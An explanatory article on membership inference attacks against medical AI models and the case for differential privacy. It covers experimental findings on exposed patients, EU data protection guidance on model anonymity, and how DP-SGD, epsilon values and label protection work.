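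Average attack success was close to that of guessing, but every dataset contained a few highly exposed patients. Their number rose with model size. On a set of 16,523 skin images, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, one in 10,000 for a larger one, one in 1,000 for a vision transformer, and one in ten for the same transformer with higher-resolution images. Pre-training does not guarantee safety, since the last of these models had been pre-trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs.

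An AUC of 0.95 is a serious risk even by the sceptics' standard. If the attack scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions of equal width, it corresponds to a TPR of about 22% at an FPR of 0.1%, and to a precision of 96% when 10% of candidates are members. However, Knolle and colleagues used random halves of a fixed pool, and Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction for this would lower the AUC to 0.88, the TPR to about 7% and the precision to 89%. Some patients with an AUC near 0.95 may be less exposed than that figure suggests, but those well above it would still be at serious risk.

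The exposed patients tended to come from small groups. Among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most vulnerable 1% as overall. The models were trained to predict breast density, and their training data did not include the tumour findings. Some emergency patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs, which weakens the objection that these attacks assume implausible knowledge.

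The team also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models on ordinary hardware, using one existing model trained on a third dataset instead of training shadow models. The attacks had modest success, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Part of that success may come from recognising which hospital an image came from, because the members and non-members belonged to different hospitals' datasets. A real attacker could also exploit that difference.

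In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle said, "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning." Knolle and colleagues recommend DP or strict access controls for vulnerable models. In their tests, DP reduced the risk for all patients, but they concluded that full protection requires a guarantee covering all of a patient's records together.

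Once others have downloaded a hospital's model, the hospital cannot recall it, and they can try any attack that researchers later invent. Attacks already need less computation than before. LiRA typically uses more than 100 shadow models, while RMIA can work with one or two. Both Knolle's team and the sceptics tested attackers who see only the model's outputs. The sceptics acknowledge that ordinary measures may fail when data are scarce, when classes are unequal or when the attacker can see inside the model, and they recommend combining attack tests with formal guarantees then. DP's limit holds even for an attacker who has the parameters and every other training record.

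## The case for differential privacy over informal anonymisation

When FCAI announced his group's results on dataset size in November 2025, Honkela said that developers "need to use privacy-enhancing technologies such as differential privacy" to avoid exposing the people in their training data. More data lowers the average risk, but no practical amount would protect everyone. He added that Finnish law on the secondary use of health data and the new European Health Data Space Act require AI systems developed with such data to be anonymous, meaning that nobody in the training data can be identified. With differential privacy, a developer can prove that a model "can never reveal too much information about any individual".

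Whether his conclusion follows depends on how strictly the law defines anonymity and how much the proof rules out at the epsilon values developers choose.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, addressed trained models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It declined to treat all models trained on personal data as anonymous and told national authorities to decide case by case. A model is anonymous if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for "any data subject", that someone could extract personal data about the training subjects directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must take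 into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Honkela's worry about the most exposed record fits this test well. The law demands protection for every person, so a model that protects 9,999 patients and exposes one is not anonymous, however good its average. But his own wording, that identification must not be possible, is stricter than the Board's. The Board's phrase "reasonably likely" helps the sceptics, because it will usually exclude an attacker who has every training record except one.

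The Board took the same position on datasets in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. Authorities are supposed to consult its latest guidance when they assess models. The Board counts rogue employees, partners, neighbours, unethical companies and criminals among the possible attackers, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. This weakens the objection that it is contrived to assume an attacker who already holds someone's record. But the Board judges an attack by whether its answers are precise and reliable enough to single a person out and treat them differently, so the sceptics' calculations about precision are still relevant.

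None of this makes DP compulsory. The 2024 opinion lists it among the methods that authorities should look for, alongside ordinary measures against overfitting, and the Board treats no single measure as conclusive. But the Board gives attack tests limited weight, because a model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. France's data protection authority, CNIL, takes a similar view in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It counts the absence of formal guarantees such as DP as a warning sign, along with fine-tuning on personal data and the presence of rare records. For example, CNIL describes a model that predicts lung cancer from air pollution, trained on patients from a region where some areas are poorly represented, and considers those rare records alone enough to justify attack tests.

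So "need" is stronger than what the GDPR requires. A developer may argue in other ways that a model is anonymous, or accept that it contains personal data and comply with the GDPR when using and sharing it. If Honkela is right about the health-data laws, developers working under them don't have the second option, which makes his argument much stronger for their models than for AI in general.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states opposed that change from February 2026 and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that position on 21 October. The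 European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and negotiations on the final text could not start until it did.

### Why informal measures give no comparable guarantee

Removing names does not stop a membership inference attack. The attacker already has the record and only needs the model to respond differently to records it was trained on. The tissue images in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments had no names on them, but LiRA still identified some of them as training data. Output filters that block names or phone numbers don't stop the attack either, because they leave a classifier's confidence scores unchanged. A developer could hide the scores and return only the predicted label, but Pradhan and colleagues point out that some attacks need only the label.

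In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argues that a model still memorises some of its data despite the usual protective measures. The measures he lists are deleting identifiers, removing duplicates, regularisation (which discourages overfitting), training a chatbot to refuse, and filtering its answers. He thinks these reduce accidents in normal use and make an attack slightly harder, but a cleverer attack may still extract the memorised data.

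Honkela's heading, "Ad hoc protections don't work", is too sweeping for image classifiers, since measures against overfitting clearly weakened LiRA in the sceptics' experiments. But that result puts no upper bound on how well a better attack could work, or on the risk to the most exposed person. Desfontaines points out in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, a reply to the German data protection authority, that failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million at risk.

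Filters are still useful for collecting less data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggests using them to keep unnecessary personal data out of training sets. A model cannot leak a record it was not trained on, but a filter does not limit what the model reveals about the records that remain.

Honkela is more hopeful about synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. "At its best, synthetic data can be completely anonymous," he says in the University of Helsinki's *Synthetic data can protect privacy*. His group's privacy guarantee comes from generating the data under DP, not from the records being artificial. A generator trained on real patients can memorise their records like any other model, and Desfontaines warns against treating its output as anonymous by default.

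Differential privacy adds noise, so a researcher who analysed one synthetic dataset as if it were real would be too confident in the results. A method that Räisä, Jälkö, Kaski and Honkela published in 2023 therefore generates several different synthetic datasets. The researcher analyses each one and combines the results in a way that accounts for the extra uncertainty. Honkela says that some information is always lost and that strict anonymity makes the results less accurate. He recommends synthetic data for teaching, software development and preliminary analysis, though researchers may have to repeat the analysis on the real records.

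Machine unlearning aims to remove a person's influence from a model already trained on their data. According to *Data Protection Day*, a short account of an interview with Honkela for the LUMI AI Factory, this remains largely theoretical unless the developer used a special training method from the start. Even a perfect technique would not change copies that other people had already downloaded. A developer who plans to release a model publicly therefore has to protect the people in its training data while training it.

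### How private training limits each record

In detail, one training step of DP-SGD goes as follows.

1. The program draws a random batch of about B records.
2. For each record i, it computes the gradient g_i, the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that record. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, without changing its direction.
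4. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total, and divides by B.
5. It updates the model, and a "privacy accountant" adds this step's privacy loss to a running total that becomes the final epsilon.

As a formula, the update is based on

(1/B) × [Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise]

where ‖g_i‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, an unusual patient whose gradient has a length of 20 gets the same maximum influence as a patient whose gradient has a length of 1. With σ = 1, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation as large as the biggest push that any single record can give. Over many steps those pushes could still add up, which is why the accountant has to count them.

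The formula also shows why DP works best on large datasets. If a hospital has 1,000 records and trains on batches of 100, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01. With 100,000 records and batches of 10,000, each record still has a one-in-ten chance of entering a batch, so the privacy loss per step is the same, but the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.0001.

Small datasets leak the most without DP but also lose the most accuracy with it, which complicates Honkela's argument. Unusual patients are in a similar position, because the cap on each record's influence probably removes most from the records the model fits worst, which may be the most useful for training. The case for DP is strongest for rare diseases, where it also reduces accuracy the most.

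### What the proof rules out at epsilon 8

The table applies the formal limit with a delta of 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its last column gives the highest precision an attacker could reach if 10% of the people they test are members.

| Epsilon | Highest possible TPR | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

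At epsilon = 8, the formal guarantee does not rule out an attack that identifies almost everyone in the training data, yet developers often use values in this range. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, cite industrial systems with an epsilon of 7 or more and call the theoretical guarantees at that level "essentially vacuous". But they also cite the 2022 paper that introduced LiRA as evidence that differentially private training with an epsilon of 8 or more is highly effective against the best attacks.

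Their explanation is that real attackers know much less than the one DP guards against. Lowy and colleagues assume an attacker who has a list of twice as many people as the training set contains, and knows only that the developer picked half of them at random. He is still well informed, but his uncertainty about everyone else helps to hide the person he is after. For one DP method and certain populations, they calculate that a guarantee with epsilon = 7.5 protects against him as well as epsilon = 0.1 would. He would be right at most 52.5% of the time about a person who is equally likely to be in the training set or not. That method chooses one of a set of options, so the figure does not carry over to a neural network. They also analyse adding normally distributed noise, as DP-SGD does.

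The gap matters a good deal for the claim that protection is "proven". The theorem still holds at epsilon = 8, but in practice people are protected mostly by the attacker's ignorance and the failure of the attacks that researchers have tried. The sceptics offer the same kind of evidence for ordinary training. A developer who advertises a mathematical guarantee without giving epsilon tells the public very little, and Honkela's "too much information" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses epsilon.

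Training at epsilon = 8 may still be worthwhile because the cap applies to every record at every step, including unusual records that measures against overfitting can miss. Such a model may also satisfy the GDPR, since the Board's test concerns attackers who are reasonably likely to exist. But the proof alone would not establish this, so the developer would have to argue it from attack tests and the circumstances of the release.

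A smaller epsilon would rule out successful membership inference even by Jebreel and colleagues' standard of 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members. Leaving delta aside, no attacker can reach that precision if epsilon is below about 5.1, whatever they know about the other records. The opinion sets no value for epsilon, and CNIL mentions only "acceptable levels" of DP.

### The unpaid cost of tuning

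Developers seldom train a model just once. They try various learning rates and batch sizes, then release only the final model, trained with the best combination. In DP theory, every run counts towards the total privacy loss because each one used the sensitive data. The simplest rule adds the epsilons together, so 20 trials and a final run at epsilon = 1 each would give a total of 21. Tighter accounting methods give smaller totals, but they restrict how the developer can search and still give a much weaker guarantee than a single run. Pradhan and colleagues write that the studies with the best results usually ignore the privacy loss from tuning, so the epsilon those studies report is lower than it would be if every run were counted.

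The group tested whether the omission does any harm. They tuned some private image classifiers on their training data and others on separate data from the same population, then attacked the finished models. Tuning on the training data produced no statistically significant increase in vulnerability. This makes sense, since a few settings can carry little information about any one person. But the result is again a measurement, it covers only attackers who see just the final model, and it does not restore the stronger guarantee. A developer who wants the single-run epsilon to hold strictly can tune on data that need no protection.

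### Accuracy, computing time and expertise

Honkela and Kaski acknowledged in their interview with CSC that DP can make a model less accurate. They said that careful adjustment limits the loss but takes a lot of computation and expertise. The aim of their project is an AI assistant that would make these adjustments for less experienced users. Honkela is more upbeat in his interview with the University of Helsinki, where he says that private training methods can already "combine sufficient accuracy with privacy" in many applications.

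That is plausible for fine-tuning and much less so for training from scratch. Pradhan and colleagues themselves describe image classifiers trained from scratch under DP as unsuitable for real use, because they perform much worse than ordinary models even on simple benchmarks. The best private models start from a network already trained on public data. It can recognise shapes and textures before it is trained on patient data, so it has less to learn during the noisy steps. Training only small adjustment layers gives a similar balance of accuracy and privacy to retraining the whole network, with much less computation.

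This solution leaves the public data unprotected. That hardly matters for photographs of dogs and cars, but it matters for language models, which developers pre-train on web pages full of personal information. Desfontaines argues that DP cannot protect people in such data, because the developer would first have to know which text belongs to which person. He thinks it can work for fine-tuning on a dataset that the developer understands. In Honkela's example of the mental health chat service, DP could protect the patients whose conversations were used for fine-tuning. It would not protect novels that the underlying model had already memorised, so Honkela's remedy covers less of the generative AI problem than his remark about copyright might suggest.

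Private training is also slower, mainly because the program must compute and shorten a separate gradient for every record. Honkela's group and collaborators at NVIDIA measured this slowdown and found ways to reduce it. Their paper won the top prize at an IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning in March 2026. In FCAI's *Faster AI systems that are also privacy-preserving*, doctoral researcher Sebastian Rodriguez says their method can run twice as fast as standard software such as Opacus. They trained computer vision models, and he names large language models as the next step.

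Mistakes in the software may be a more serious problem than speed. "Implementing differential privacy securely is hard," Honkela said in the interview behind *Data Protection Day*, though he sees tools such as OpenDP making it more accessible. The calculated privacy loss is correct only if the program does what the mathematics assumes. One common calculation assumes that each record enters each batch by an independent random draw. A program that shuffles the data and works through it in order is faster but violates that assumption, and the trained model will still look normal.

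Attacks can expose some of these errors. Antti Koskela, a former member of Honkela's group, describes such audits in FCAI's *AI's blabbing problem* as a check that the "math, calculations, and implementations are correct". So even a developer with a proof of differential privacy should attack the model before releasing it.

### Protecting membership is not the same as protecting a diagnosis

The two datasets in the definition of DP can differ either in whether they include a record or in what that record contains. Most software uses the first comparison, which is the right one for hiding whether someone took part. But an attacker may already know that a patient was in a study and want to learn the diagnosis used as the label for the patient's scan. The relevant datasets then both include the patient, with different diagnoses.

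Pradhan, Jälkö, Zanella-Béguelin and Honkela show in *Beyond Membership* (2026) that the usual accounting overstates the protection in this second case. Removing a record from a training step takes away one gradient of length at most C, and the noise is chosen to hide a change of that size. Changing the record's label replaces that gradient with another, which can move the total by as much as 2C if the two point in opposite directions. Since replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, a reported epsilon of 4 guarantees no better than 8 for the label, with a somewhat larger delta.

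The four researchers also built attacks to test whether this happens in practice. The attacks extracted more information than the reported epsilon allowed, but never more than the epsilon calculated for replaced records. The theorem was correct, but it had been cited for a protection it did not cover. Developers can avoid this error by calculating epsilon for replaced records and adding enough noise to reach their target, which will reduce accuracy somewhat. The epsilon for replaced records is often the appropriate one for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on diagnoses, because the list of participants may be far less secret than their diagnoses.
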